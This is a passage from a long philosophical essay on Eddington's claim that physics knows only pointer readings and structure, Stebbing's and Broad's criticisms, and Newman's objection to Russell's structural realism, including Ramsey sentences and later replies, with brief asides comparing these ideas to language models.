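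He expects the reader to object that it was not a pointer reading that slid down the hill. He agrees that something slid, but thinks physicists can describe it only as a bundle of readings. They replace its bulk with readings from a pair of calipers, and its greyish colour with readings from a photometer at various wavelengths. For each feature of the elephant there are then three things:

1. a mental image, such as the look of something large and grey, which is in the mind and not in the external world;
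2. a counterpart in the external world, whose nature is "inscrutable";
3. a set of pointer readings, which physicists can connect with other pointer readings.

Einstein had taught physicists to define each quantity by the way they measure it, so the two tons need not measure how much matter there is in the elephant. Old textbooks defined mass as "quantity of matter", but the method they gave for measuring it had nothing to do with that definition. Eddington calls the belief that the method measured the quantity of matter "a pious opinion".

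### A circle of definitions

Explaining matter by pointer readings is circular, because the instruments that give the readings, such as weighing machines, are themselves made of matter. Eddington illustrates this with Einstein's law of gravitation, which restricts the values of certain quantities called potentials. Physicists calculate potentials from intervals, which are separations between events in space and time. They measure intervals with scales and clocks, which are made of matter. For the purposes of mechanics, matter is whatever has mass, momentum and stress, which Einstein's theory defines by formulas that contain the potentials.

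Physicists can still check whether readings agree with one another as the laws require, so the circle of definitions does not make the theory empty. But the definitions fix only how the terms are related, much as Newman's ring of acquaintances fixed only who knew whom among the four people.

Eddington then imagines that a Mr X interrupts at the word "matter" to say he knows what matter is. That breaks the circle, but now matter is something Mr X knows, and somebody has to explain Mr X. Physicists reasonably leave him out, but Eddington thinks a philosopher can't, because only an observer can tell the actual world from one that is merely possible. He describes a "Utopia" that obeys all our laws of nature and has better stars and cities, but doesn't exist. Its clocks keep time with its planets and its light falls on retinas, all equally unreal, so no calculation within the circle would show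 that Utopia doesn't exist. For Eddington, the only test is whether the disturbance in a brain becomes conscious experience.

Eddington says that we could not define the actuality of a world without minds, because we have to define a property by the way we recognise it. He does not say that such a world would be no more actual than Utopia. His principle about definition is doubtful outside physics. Doctors recognise measles partly by the rash, but measles is an infection. In the same way, consciousness could be how people recognise the actual world without being part of what makes it actual.

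### The mind as a receiving station

Eddington gave the best-known statement of his view about signals in a lecture to his fellow Quakers, *Science and the Unseen World* (Eddington, 1929). He describes how some influence from a lump of matter reaches the end of a nerve and starts a series of changes that travels to a brain cell. There "a mystery happens", and a sensation arises in the mind. He compares the mind to a "central receiving station" that reads the dots and dashes of the incoming nerve signals. Signals that recur become familiar, as the call sign 5XX did to radio listeners. But a broadcasting station is nothing like its call sign, and he thinks tables and chairs are equally unlike the signals we receive from them. In his view, we can work out a framework, but the things in it remain unknown, like x in algebra.

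The passage makes three claims, and the support for each is different.

The first is that people have inferred everything they know about matter from nerve signals. Nobody sees a table without nerves, but people don't begin with facts about their nerves and reason from them to tables, and most people who have known about tables had never heard of nerves. Reid could say that the signals are part of how we see the table rather than our evidence for it.

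The nerves are also a problem, since they are matter too. C. E. M. Joad, a philosopher fairly sympathetic to Eddington, pointed out that if Eddington knows external events only by their effects on his brain, and knows his brain only by its effects on his brain, it is hard to say what he knows at all. According to *The Philosopher Versus the Physicist*, a paper on Eddington's reply to his critics, Eddington thought this a good question and answered that "what we know is structure". This answer is at least consistent, since we can know that one thing varies with another all the way along the chain without knowing what any link is in itself. But it means Eddington can't take his own picture of stations and wires too literally.

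The second claim, that signals need not resemble their source, is easy to accept. A distress call in Morse code is nothing like a sinking ship. Eddington goes further and says that tables and chairs *cannot* be like the signals or the sensations they produce, but this doesn't follow. The current in a telephone wire rises and falls in the same pattern as the speaker's voice, and the earpiece turns it back into a sound much like the original. Some agreement in pattern is necessary for signals to carry information.

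The third claim, that the intrinsic nature of the source can't pass through the channel, doesn't follow from the second claim alone. The word "red" is not red, but someone can learn a car's colour from it if she has seen red and knows what the word refers to. Nobody could have learned to interpret nerve signals that way because, as Hume argued about perceptions, nobody can compare them with their source.

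A better argument for the third claim starts with two sources that differ in their intrinsic nature but affect their surroundings, and our nerves, in exactly the same way. They would send the same signals, so we could not work out from the signals which source we had. If the difference in nature changed what the sources did, we might detect it, but only as another difference in pattern. This seems right for a receiver that has only signals to go on, but it assumes that there is more to a thing than what it does. Someone who thinks that a thing just is its powers to affect other things will say that nothing is missing from the signals.

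### What "reads" assumes

A telegraph operator hears the clicks, knows Morse code and can write down the message. If the mind read nerve signals this way, it would have to be aware of them, but nobody is aware of the signals in their own optic nerve. A reader inside the brain would also need some way of understanding what it read, which would require another reader inside the first.

We can avoid this by using "reads" as loosely as we use "inference" for a language model, so that the signals need only leave the receiver in a state that fits their source. But a seismograph reads earthquakes in this sense, and nobody thinks it understands them. Eddington's picture includes an operator who already understands, so it can't explain how receiving signals leads to understanding. It also can't show that a system lacks understanding because the system only receives signals, since in this picture people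 also learn about matter only through signals.

Later in the lecture, Eddington gives an example that bears on the difference between reading and merely reacting. A boy thinks of "7 times 9", and his next thought is "65". Everything in his brain has obeyed the laws of nature, just as it would have if he had thought "63". Eddington concludes that those laws can't explain what makes a thought correct.

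Reading has the same feature, since anyone who can read a message can misread it. But a faulty calculator that displays 65 has also obeyed every law of physics, and it is still wrong, because its makers built it to multiply. So there can be error without consciousness, as long as there is a standard for being correct. The calculator gets its standard from the people who make and use it, but it is harder to say what would give a system a standard of its own.

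In another of Eddington's examples, a visitor from a distant planet studies the noise of a great city on 11 November. The traffic stops for two minutes and then starts again, which reminds the visitor of a total eclipse, when the light went away for about as long. He traces the silence to brakes, pedals, feet, muscles and nerves, but never finds out that it was Armistice Day. Eddington wants to show that someone who attends only to physical things can miss the essential part of an experience. However, the visitor could have learned what the silence meant from a newspaper, which would have reached him through the same kinds of signals. Someone who knows enough about the people producing such signals can learn their meaning from them, but cannot learn the intrinsic nature of things that way.

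Eddington did not think the receiving station was a complete picture of the mind. He says in the lecture that consciousness is "not wholly, nor even primarily" a device for receiving sense-impressions, and he mentions responsibility, aspiration, doubt and the impulse that makes scientists seek truth. A station that only received messages would not care whether they were true. Eddington was defending religious experience, but one can accept his remark without the defence. Comparing a language model to the receiving station therefore covers only what Eddington thought was the smaller part of what a mind does.

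### The exception for one's own mind

Eddington says that a physicist who examines a living brain finds atoms, electrons and fields of force like those in a stone, and that none of them is a thought. Victorian physicists found this baffling because they thought they knew that atoms were tiny billiard balls, which don't think. Eddington replies that they knew only a schedule of pointer readings attached to an unknown background, and that the readings don't rule out a background that thinks.

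Eddington says he knows the background in one case, his own brain, where he has an insight into what lies behind the pointer readings and finds consciousness. He expects the background of everything else to be "continuous" with this, though mostly not conscious. He sums up the view as "the stuff of the world is mind-stuff", and adds at once that he doesn't exactly mean mind and doesn't at all mean stuff.

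The first step, that physics does not rule out a thinking collection of atoms, is the strongest. If physicists know only the structure of atoms, they can't know that atoms are the wrong sort of thing to form a mind. But this only removes an objection and doesn't explain why brains think and stones don't.

In the second step, Eddington identifies his consciousness with what lies behind the readings of his brain. This is a hypothesis rather than an observation, because he knows his thoughts in one way and his brain in another. He says that self-knowledge does not reveal the carbon in his own brain, which he has to infer by the same route as the carbon in Mr X's. The hypothesis is reasonable because it would explain why thoughts and brain activity change together, but that would also happen if the brain caused thoughts without being identical to them.

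The step to the rest of the world is much weaker. It generalises from one case, as Mill did about other minds, but to things far less like the original. Eddington argues that physical terms are linked in a circle, so whatever nature one has must run through all of them. But the links are between pointer readings, from which, by his own account, we learn nothing about nature, so nobody could tell if the nature changed halfway round the circle. He is also selective about what he extends to the inorganic world. In a footnote he allows that the sense of time passing, which he calls "becoming", may hold there, but he says it would be absurd to suppose that reasoning does.

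His defence is that our own minds give us our only hint of what underlies the readings. He says it is silly to attach them to something "concrete" that couldn't think, and then to wonder where thought comes from. This is a good reply to someone who claims to know that matter is nothing like mind, but one can also say that one doesn't know whether it is. Eddington rejects the name "neutral stuff" because it suggests two ways of knowing the stuff, and he thinks the only way is through the mind. Yet if most of it is not conscious, it isn't clear what calling it mental adds. The argument still has supporters. *The Philosopher Versus the Physicist* notes its similarity to the views of present-day panpsychists such as Philip Goff, who hold that mind or something like it is found throughout nature.

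### Other people's minds

Eddington has direct insight into only one mind, his own. In 1928 he says he believes in other people's minds on "fairly plausible evidence", and that he grants them equal status with his own for reasons he would not like to have to prove conclusive. He needs other minds to exist because he thinks the hypothesis of an external world would be idle for a single consciousness, and becomes useful when it brings together what appears to many people from different points of view.

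Eddington's reasoning is circular in a way he doesn't discuss. Like Hume with his dogs, he has to assume that bodies exist before he can infer what anyone else experiences, yet he also relies on other people to justify his belief in the external world. The two beliefs may well support each other, but then neither can be the foundation for the other.

He also says that when sound waves reach Mr X's ear, Mr X moves according to what they mean, not according to an equation about the waves. Eddington thinks we can understand this only through insight into our own minds. But a voice-controlled lift goes to the fourth floor whether a child whispers "four" or a man shouts it. Its movement fits the meaning of very different sounds, and its engineers can explain every step. On an ability-based view, responding to meaning might be evidence of understanding, but it is not evidence of anything that equations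 can't describe.

Eddington gave a later account of other minds in *The Philosophy of Physical Science* (1939). According to the philosopher C. D. Broad's review, *Sir Arthur Eddington's The Philosophy of Physical Science* (1940), Eddington now called this kind of knowledge "sympathetic understanding". Each of us postulates that some of our own sensations, the ones we have when listening or reading, make us indirectly aware of somebody else's sensations. We can test such a belief only by observing the other person's body, but Eddington denied that statements about other people's sensations are just statements about their bodies. He compared the case to memory, where we base knowledge of past experiences on present ones.

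The comparison is a fair answer to someone who demands proof. Nobody can compare a memory with the original experience, and it would be foolish to give up memory for that reason. It also helps that Eddington counts uncertain beliefs as "knowledge" in the 1939 book. But the postulate doesn't tell us which cases it covers. A recorded voice gives a listener the same sensations as a speaker in the room, so we need some other reason to think anybody is behind the voice. The same is true of machines that report on their own states.

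### Stebbing's criticisms and the bus seats

The philosopher Susan Stebbing thought that Eddington had misled many people. In *Philosophy and the Physicists*, Stebbing (1937) discussed him and the physicist James Jeans because they were widely read and "not always reliable guides". She complained, as quoted in *The Philosopher Versus the Physicist*, that exact thought can't be conveyed in inexact language. Eddington had written that stepping on a plank is like stepping on a swarm of flies. Stebbing accepted similes for the general reader, but thought that a scientist who uses one must say where it breaks down.

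Stebbing's main target was the opening of the 1928 book, where Eddington describes sitting down to write at "two tables". These are the familiar table, which is coloured and solid, and the table of physics, which is nearly all empty space. Stebbing thought it absurd to ask how the two are related, since there is only one table on which Eddington could be writing. She also complained that he sometimes treats the familiar table as an illusion and sometimes the scientific one as a shadow.

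She was right about the tables, and Eddington partly admits it in the same introduction, saying that the two are no doubt to be identified with each other in some way. His argument about pointer readings needs only a second way of describing the same table.

Her criticism of what he says about chairs goes deeper. Physicists pick out a few properties of a thing and study them in isolation. It may suit them to treat a chair as a schedule of pointer readings, but it doesn't follow that a chair is one. Eddington's elephant supports her. The problem assumes that the elephant on the hill is the one that stood on the scales, and he suggests that somebody may have checked this by calling its name. He says that such a test falls outside physics, and that a physicist would have to keep the elephant in sight from the scales to the hill. But an elephant answering to its name is not inscrutable, so what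 physicists leave out may be something familiar rather than a hidden intrinsic nature.

Eddington replied in a talk to the Moral Sciences Club in Cambridge on 10 November 1938. He never published it, but *The Philosopher Versus the Physicist* prints the minutes. He complained that Stebbing had concentrated on unguarded remarks he had made for lay readers and neglected sentences he had rewritten many times. He had also stopped talking about two worlds and now preferred "two stories". To show that physicists are concerned with chairs, he pointed out that the London Passenger Transport Board had consulted them about the seats in its buses. A Mr Watson asked whether the Board had installed chairs or the structures of chairs. Eddington said that someone concerned with the structure of a chair was surely concerned with the chair. That is true, but it doesn't answer Stebbing's claim that a chair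 is more than what the physicist studies.

He also told the meeting that there was no evidence whether a chair is anything more than its structure, whereas we know that we are, because we are conscious. This is much more cautious than what he had written ten years earlier, when he expected the background of everything to be continuous with mind. It is also easier to defend, because it still makes an exception for one's own mind but no longer draws a conclusion from that about the rest of the world.

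### The fishing net

Eddington (1939), in *The Philosophy of Physical Science*, gives a new argument about the limits of physical knowledge. In Broad's summary, a man who always fishes with nets of a certain mesh notices that he has never caught a fish below a certain size, and announces a law about the size of fish. If he had looked at his net before he put to sea, he could have predicted the size limit and seen that he was entitled to conclude only that he would never *catch* a smaller fish.

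Eddington called his view "selective subjectivism". He thought that human senses, human habits of thought and the methods of physics together act like the net, and that some laws of nature describe what they catch. The elephant example illustrates how a method that accepts only measurements will return only measurements, whatever the world is like.

The mesh of a net determines the size of the smallest fish in the catch, but not how many fish there are or how big the largest one is. Eddington nevertheless claimed that one could work out all the fundamental laws of physics from facts about the observer's methods, without experiments. He claimed the same for four numbers that physicists had measured, including the ratio of the proton's mass to the electron's, about 1,840. He thought experiments would serve only to find mistakes in the reasoning.

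The book also defines structure more precisely, using the mathematical idea of a group. A group is a set of operations in which doing one and then another always has the same result as doing some single operation in the set. The set must also include an operation that changes nothing and, for each operation, one that undoes it.

We can turn a square card through 0°, 90°, 180° or 270°, and we can multiply a number by 1, i, −1 or −i, where i is the square root of −1. If we pair the four turns with the four multiplications in that order, every combination of turns matches a combination of multiplications. For example, a 90° turn followed by a 180° turn gives a 270° turn, and multiplying by i and then by −1 is the same as multiplying by −i. So the two groups have the same structure, although one consists of movements and the other of arithmetic.

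Another group of four consists of leaving the card alone, flipping it top to bottom, flipping it left to right, and turning it through 180°. Doing any of these operations twice returns the card to where it started. Two turns of 90° don't do that, so no pairing can match this group with the first.

Eddington held that physics had come to deal only with patterns of this kind. He used the definition to answer Richard Braithwaite, who had revived Newman's objection that to know only the structure of something is to know almost nothing about it. He also applied the definition to the mind. Broad read him as holding that a sensation and the brain event that goes with it are one thing, which counts as a sensation because of how it feels and as a physical event because of its relations to other things. On this view, physicists know the group structure of all human sensations, including those that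 people would have if they carried out certain experiments. Anyone who insists on giving the rest of the world an intrinsic nature can draw only on the qualities of their own sensations, but nobody has to give it one, which fits what Eddington had told the Moral Sciences Club.

### Broad's criticisms

Broad did not think a reader of the book could judge whether its main claim was true, because that depends entirely on derivations in Eddington's technical writings. When Broad asked expert colleagues whether he could rely on the derivations, they always said no, but he was sure none of them had studied the arguments. They assumed there had to be a mistake and didn't want to spend time finding it. Broad wanted a competent mathematical physicist to go through the derivations and report on them.

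Broad also had an objection that needs no physics. If all the premises of an argument are general, its conclusion can't be that some quantity has a particular value, so at least one premise must include a number. He suggested that this number might be four, since people perceive three dimensions of space and have to add a date to locate an event.

In the 1928 book, Eddington gets several other numbers from the number four. He starts with 256 measures of structure (4 × 4 × 4 × 4) and reduces them to 16 (4 × 4). He then divides the 16 into ten, from which he builds geometry and mechanics, and six, from which he builds electromagnetism. But these numbers count the quantities in a theory, and deriving the mass of a proton would take much more.

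Broad's most useful remark is that the two halves of Eddington's philosophy have little to do with each other. Physicists might know only structure, and this might be important, even if Eddington's claims about the observer's net were false or greatly exaggerated. So his failure to persuade physicists that they could have worked out the fundamental laws in advance is no reason to reject his argument about the elephant.

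Broad had raised a different difficulty at the Moral Sciences Club in 1938, according to the minutes in *The Philosopher Versus the Physicist*. He said that the Transport Board surely wanted to know about the structure of something in particular, not structure in general, and that from the end of the talk this seemed to be the structure of some experiences. Eddington replied that it possibly was, but that they were the experiences of everyone who used the buses.

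## Newman's objection that bare structure says almost nothing

In December 1927, the mathematician Max Newman spoke at a Cambridge club against Bertrand Russell's view that people can know the structure of the external world and nothing else about it. Newman argued that someone who knows only this structure knows how many things there are, and hardly anything more. Broad later raised much the same question at the club when he asked what the structure of a bus seat was a structure of.

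### Russell's causal theory of perception

In *The Analysis of Matter* (1927), Russell took the world to consist of events and called those that make up people's perceptions "percepts". He rejected phenomenalism, by which he meant the view that percepts are the only events. When several people look at a table from different sides, their percepts differ roughly as the laws of perspective require, as if arranged around a centre. Russell thought this could not be luck, so he supposed that events that nobody perceives complete the arrangement.

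Newman compares this to finding a large white screen on which a red pattern appears wherever someone treats a small patch in the right way. If the treated patches look like parts of a set of concentric circles and are a fair sample, it is reasonable to infer that the circles continue across the rest of the screen, even if nobody can treat it. He also gives a reason to doubt that anyone really believes phenomenalism. Nobody was there when the Solar System formed, so a phenomenalist has to suppose that the clues astronomers used to work out its history exist only to delude them.

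Russell relied on two assumptions to infer what events nobody perceives are like. *Everything you always wanted to know about structural realism* (Frigg and Votsis, 2011) sets them out separately. The first is that different percepts are caused by different stimuli. If a woman sees a red patch beside a green one, the light from the two patches must differ in some way. The second is that relations between percepts correspond to relations between their causes, with the same logical properties. If she hears three notes, each higher than the last, the three stimuli also form a series in some respect. Physicists call this respect frequency, but in Russell's view they know only that it puts the stimuli in an order that matches the order of the notes.

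The assumption that different percepts have different causes does not hold in reverse. Russell accepted that many different events on the sun can produce the same percept, and that two things that look alike to the naked eye can look different under a microscope. So the causes have at least as much structure as the percepts, and may have more. Frigg and Votsis defend the assumption by pointing out that if the same tiger looked completely different each time, it would be a miracle if anyone recognised it in time to escape. This is a good reason to rely on the assumption, at least for someone who already accepts that external objects such as tigers exist.

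Neither assumption tells anyone what the causes are like in themselves, so Russell concluded that people can infer only their structure. Newman found this attractive, partly because it gives a clear meaning to some old questions, such as whether matter consists of atoms. He suggested that it does if its structure is like that of the London Underground, where the passages, halls and tubes fall into groups, the stations. The best way to describe the whole Underground is to draw a plan of each station and then a map on which each station is a dot. Newman thought that whether matter has this sort of structure was a real question, which physicists had to settle from the evidence, and that the answer was yes.

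### The theorem

On Russell's theory, if people know only that a relation exists and has a certain structure, W, they can say only, "There is a relation R such that the world has structure W with respect to R." Newman pointed out that this is true of any collection with the right number of things, so whether the world has structure W is only a question about how many things it contains.

The proof is short:

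1. Draw a diagram with structure W, using dots for things and lines for the relation.
2. Take any collection with as many members as there are dots, and pair each member with a dot in any way you like.
3. Define R as the relation that two members have whenever a line joins their dots.

R has structure W because step 3 copies W from the diagram. The proof uses only the number of members, and it also works for infinite collections and for relations among three or more things. R may be useless, but by Russell's own definition any list of pairs counts as a relation.

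Newman's example of four people, A, B, C and D, shows how much information this removes. Four people form six pairs. A relation that holds in both directions, as acquaintance does, either holds or doesn't hold for each pair, so there are 2⁶ = 64 possible relations. Three of them are rings: A–B–C–D–A, A–B–D–C–A and A–C–B–D–A.

The claim "Some relation on these four people forms a ring" is true whoever they are and whomever they know, because the 64 possible relations always include the three rings. It conveys no information to someone who already knows that there are four people. The claim "Acquaintance forms a ring among these four people" is true in only 3 of the 64 cases. If all 64 are equally likely, it conveys log₂(64/3), or about 4.4 bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with even odds. Learning exactly who knows whom would take six bits, so the claim about acquaintance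 conveys nearly three quarters of that information. Both claims mention the same people and structure, and all the information comes from naming the relation.

The objection also applies to atoms. Given enough events, there is always some relation that groups them into "stations", so the claim that matter has an atomic structure with respect to some relation or other follows from the number of events. But physicists did not discover atoms by counting events. Russell therefore had to either keep the thesis that people know only structure, which makes nearly all of physics trivial, or admit that they also know something about the relation, which makes the thesis false.

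### Real relations and important ones

Newman anticipated the natural reply that the relation in the proof is not a legitimate one. He considered a distinction between "real" relations and "fictitious" ones, where a fictitious relation is just a list of the things it holds between. Suppose there are four things named a, α, β and γ, and a relation that holds between a and each of the others but between no other pairs. If the relation is defined only by listing those pairs, it is fictitious. But a is a Latin letter and the other names are Greek, so "has a name from a different alphabet" holds between exactly the same pairs, and it is not just a list. Anyone who can name the things can construct a relation this way for any structure.

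The relation between names is obviously trivial, so a defender of Russell has to say that only *important* relations count. Russell had used the word "important" when he discussed geometry. The axioms of geometry can be about places in space or about sets of numbers, and only the interpretation in terms of places is part of physics. Newman replied that Russell could justify that choice because places have some connection with percepts and the numbers don't. In the present case the objects are already settled, and there is no basis for choosing between the relations, because Russell says we know only which objects they connect. Newman thought it absurd to treat importance as a basic quality of the world which nobody can analyse further. Researchers who look for the structure of the world inside a neural network face the same difficulty if they may choose the relation after seeing the network's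 states.

Newman himself suggested that people have direct knowledge of one relation, "causal proximity". They know what it means for two events to happen near each other or to overlap, and can then infer the structure of unperceived events with respect to this relation. He didn't claim the suggestion was free of difficulties. People learn about proximity from pairs of percepts, and it isn't clear that the concept still applies inside an atom. And if people can know this relation directly, one can ask why they can't also know other things about the external world directly.

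### Russell's letter

Russell wrote to Newman on 24 April 1928 that he had read the paper "with great interest and some dismay". He agreed that his statements about knowing only structure were either false or trivial, and was somewhat ashamed at not having noticed it himself, but said he had not really meant them. He had always assumed that percepts and other events belong to the same space and time, and that a percept can overlap with an event nobody perceives. He called this overlap "co-punctuality" and believed that people can perceive it. He had not had time to work out how far this would answer Newman's objection, and he asked whether Newman had any ideas that were "not merely negative".

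In the letter, Russell agreed that in his thesis he asserted nothing about the physical world except the number of its members. He added in brackets that this is less trivial than it seems if, as is quite likely, the number is finite. Landini (2017), in *Well-Ordering in the Russell–Newman Controversy*, argues that a "not" is missing and that Russell meant "not finite". His argument concerns well-ordered series, in which any events we pick out include an earliest one. Three events can form only one pattern of this kind: first, second, third. Infinitely many events can form more than one, since they can run 1, 2, 3 and so on without end, or run that way with one more event after all the rest. So the number of events determines the pattern only if that number is finite. Russell had assumed well-ordered events when he constructed points of space-time, and Landini thinks Russell had them in mind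 when he wrote to Newman.

The typed letter is evidence against this. Russell corrected its spelling by hand, and Landini concedes that there is no sign of a missing word, although he thinks the remark has a negative sense even as it stands. But the remark also makes sense taken literally. If the number of events is finite, stating that number makes a definite claim about the world that could be wrong. A "not" wouldn't have helped Russell anyway, because Newman's theorem also covers infinite collections, so a suitable choice of relation could arrange the events in either of the infinite patterns.

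People also disagree about how much Russell gave up. Votsis (2003), in *Is Structure Not Enough?*, says that Russell abandoned the pure form of the view and never returned to Newman's problem. Landini says that Russell never changed his mind, because he admitted only that people know percepts to be correlated with their causes, and they can know this without knowing what the causes are like. If Landini is right, Russell kept the spirit of his thesis. But he could not keep the thesis as he had stated it, because knowing that one thing causes another is more than knowing that some relation holds between them.

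### Braithwaite and Eddington

Eddington's view was close enough to Russell's for Newman's objection to apply to it too. The philosopher Richard Braithwaite raised the objection in 1940, after reading Eddington's *The Philosophy of Physical Science*. Graham Solomon reports in *An addendum to Demopoulos and Friedman (1985)* (1989) that Braithwaite believed Newman had shown that "structure depends upon content". Eddington replied in 1941 by appealing to group structure, the pattern in which operations, such as turns of a square card, combine. Solomon concludes that Eddington misunderstood how general Newman's argument was.

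The four seasons show why Solomon seems to be right. We can pair spring, summer, autumn and winter with turns of the card through 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°, and combine seasons the way the turns combine. Summer combined with autumn is then winter, because 90° and 180° add up to 270°, and the seasons have the group structure of the turns. If we instead pair spring with leaving the card alone and the other seasons with the two flips and the half turn, the seasons have the other four-member group structure, in which any season combined with itself is spring, though nothing about the seasons has changed. So "there is a way of combining these four things that gives the group of the turns" is true of any four things, just as it was with the ring.

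A claim about group structure is very informative once someone has specified what "combining" means. There are 4¹⁶ (about 4.3 billion) ways to fill in the 16 entries of a table for combining four things, and only 12 of them have the structure of the turns. If every table were equally likely, the claim that one named way of combining has this structure would convey about 28 bits, far more than the claim about acquaintance. Eddington could fairly say that for physicists "combining" means carrying out one operation and then another. But then physicists know what the operations are and what it is to carry out one after another, so they know more than structure.

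He had another possible reply, which he had partly adopted in 1938 when he allowed that the structure physicists study may be the structure of people's experiences. People know some of the relations among their own experiences, so claims about the structure of those relations are not trivial. But those claims are about experience, not about whatever lies behind it.

### The Ramsey sentence

For decades after this exchange, few philosophers paid attention to Newman's paper. They returned to it because of a device that Frank Ramsey, another Cambridge philosopher, had described in 1929. Write a scientific theory as one long sentence, with O for its terms for observable things and T for its terms for unobservable ones:

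Θ(O₁, …, Oₙ; T₁, …, Tₘ)

Then replace each T with a variable, and say at the start that there are properties or relations for the variables to stand for:

∃t₁ … ∃tₘ Θ(O₁, …, Oₙ; t₁, …, tₘ)

This is the theory's Ramsey sentence, and it has the same observable consequences as the theory. The philosopher Grover Maxwell, who coined the term "structural realism" in 1968, used it to explain how people can understand theories about things they never perceive. His example, as Frigg and Votsis give it, is the theory that if a radium atom decays, a suitably placed Geiger counter clicks. Its Ramsey sentence is "There are two properties such that, if anything has both of them, the counter clicks", which doesn't mention radium or decay.

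This is a very weak claim. We can make it true, whatever the counter does, by choosing two properties that nothing has together, such as being round and being square. Adding that some radium atoms decay strengthens the theory, because the Ramsey sentence then requires something to have both properties. But if the counter clicks, we can choose properties that everything has. So although the original theory was about atoms, its Ramsey sentence is true as long as the counter clicks and at least one unobservable thing exists.

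*The Concept of Structure in The Analysis of Matter* argues that any consistent theory with true observable consequences also has a true Ramsey sentence, provided there are the right number of unobservable things. Two theories with the same observable consequences, one about waves and the other about particles, could therefore both have true Ramsey sentences. Demopoulos and Friedman conclude that Russell's view collapses into the phenomenalism he wanted to avoid, because it would let physicists say nothing about the unperceived world except how many things it contains. They first made this argument in 1985, and it revived interest in Newman's objection.

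A Ramsey sentence is more than a claim about number, because it keeps the theory's observational terms, and what physicists predict about clicks and pointer readings can be very informative. *The Newman Objection to Ramsey Sentence Structuralism* (2013) criticizes some philosophers for missing this. It is also wrong to say that a Ramsey sentence is a truth of logic whenever its predictions are correct and the number of things is right. According to Frigg and Votsis, it is true exactly when the theory has a model, a system in which all the theory's claims are true, whose observable part has the same structure as the observable world and which has the right number of unobservable things. When the models are infinite, a theory can fail this condition even though every observable consequence anyone could derive from it is true. But this doesn't help the structural realist much, since it still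 leaves nothing to discover about unobservable things except how many there are.

### Relations that people perceive

Russell replied that people perceive some relations and so know more about them than their structure. Pashby (2015), in *Understanding Russell's Response to Newman*, thinks this reply is enough. On his account, Newman found only an ambiguity in Russell's theory, and Russell didn't need to claim any more knowledge of external relations than he already had.

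The reply clearly works for percepts. Anyone who sees four coloured patches can see which ones touch, and "touching forms a ring among these patches" conveys as much as the claim about acquaintance. The difficulty is getting from the patches to their unperceived causes. If Russell says that the causes have *some* relation that forms a ring, the claim is trivial again. If he says that they have the *same* relation, people know what at least one relation outside their minds is like. In the letter he seems to accept this for co-punctuality. But in *The Analysis of Matter* he warns against assuming that physical space is the space people see, and makes an exception only for time.

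Demopoulos and Friedman find the reply artificial. Russell had ruled out direct knowledge of relations that reach beyond percepts, then allowed one when he needed it, without explaining what had changed. This is a fair criticism of Russell, but his reply has a sensible basis. People learn what "larger than" means from things they can see, and they seem to mean the same thing when they say one molecule is larger than another.

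Pierre Cruse applied this idea to Ramsey sentences in 2005. He proposed keeping words such as "larger than" even when they apply to unobservable things, and replacing only words for relations that nobody can observe. It would then be a real discovery that a molecule of sulphur hexafluoride has the shape of an octahedron. But Frigg and Votsis report that Peter Ainsworth proved a theorem very like the original one for the words that are still replaced. So the reply allows us to know the shapes and sizes of unobservable things, and perhaps their positions, but not properties such as charge or spin, or even the structure of those properties.

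### Natural and causal relations

Another reply is that only natural relations count, meaning those that mark real divisions in the world, such as (presumably) "has the same charge as" but not "has a name from a different alphabet". Newman had called it absurd to treat importance as a basic quality, but Rudolf Carnap did something very similar in the same year. As Demopoulos and Friedman describe it, Carnap wanted to define every scientific term by structure alone, but noticed that shuffling the basic elements could produce a different relation with exactly the same structure. To exclude such relations, he proposed to count only "founded" ones, which correspond to something people can experience, and to treat being founded as a basic concept of logic. It is hard to see how it could be one, since logic alone can't determine which relations people can experience.

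David Lewis's 1983 version is more plausible because he treats it as a fact about the world that some relations are more natural than others. Stathis Psillos objects that people can't tell which relations are natural without already knowing more than structure. This objection may not hold, because someone can claim that *some* natural relation forms a ring among four things without knowing which relation it is. She needs to understand what "natural" means, but she doesn't need a list of natural relations.

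How much her claim conveys depends on how many natural relations there are. Suppose each is equally likely to have any of the 64 patterns, independently of the others. If there is only one natural relation, the chance that it forms a ring is 3 in 64, and her claim conveys the full 4.4 bits. With ten natural relations, the chance that at least one forms a ring is about 38%, and the claim conveys about 1.4 bits. With a hundred, the chance is over 99%, and the claim conveys almost nothing. Newman made the general point that even if there were a special class of relations, we would still need evidence that some structures do not come from any relation in the class.

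Joseph Melia and Juha Saatsi added in 2006 that theories describe which properties depend on which others as a matter of law, which an ordinary Ramsey sentence can't express. They suggested adding phrases such as "it is physically necessary that". This blocks the proof, but only if we understand physical necessity, and Hume doubted that anyone has an idea of it beyond one sort of thing regularly following another. If he is right, causal claims describe patterns in time, and the extra knowledge this reply allows is about the order of events in time.

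The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Realism* reports Demopoulos's simpler objection that people can make significant claims about relations that are not natural. Physicists don't use the relation of acquaintance, for example, yet the claim that it forms a ring was informative. It was informative because we knew which relation it was about, and calling a relation natural is a poor substitute for that knowledge.

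### Structure found by observation

Votsis denies that the structural claim was ever trivial. Suppose a man has one collection of 133 objects and another of 123. He can work out by arithmetic that 133 + 123 = 256, or he can count all the objects and get the same answer. He learns something about the objects by counting them, even though he could have done the sum without them, and a miscount would matter. Votsis argues that, similarly, set theory provides every structure a given number of things could have, but physicists can learn only from observation which of these structures to attribute to the world.

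The example doesn't quite fit, because the man has to count to learn that he has 133 objects in one pile; he can't work it out by arithmetic alone. But the claim that *some* relation on his 256 objects has structure W follows from the number of objects alone, and no observation can make that claim more informative. Observation helps only if physicists claim that a particular relation has structure W.

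Votsis does specify a particular relation. Physicists observe relations between observable things, work out their structure, and infer that the corresponding relations between unobservable things have the same structure. Frigg and Votsis describe these unobservable relations as the causes of the ones people perceive. The claim is then that whichever relation is responsible for what people observe has structure W, not just that some relation has it. This claim could easily be false, and it doesn't require anyone to know what the relation is like in itself.

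Votsis also appeals to W. V. O. Quine, who argued that there is no absolute way to pick out the things a theory is about. Whenever someone explains what a term refers to, she uses other terms that need explaining too. If Quine is right, people who claim more than structural knowledge can't single out a relation either, and structural realists are no worse off than anyone else. But Quine's argument doesn't make the structural claim any less trivial, so the reply still depends on its causal part for that.

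Of the three replies, this one stays closest to what Russell wanted, because the only knowledge it adds is that external relations cause perceived relations and share their structure. Votsis admits that these assumptions are questionable, but points out that Newman's theorem does not challenge them. Hume's argument about external causes does, but someone who answers Hume by inference to the best explanation can then use the same causes to answer Newman.

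## What tests can establish about a sealed system

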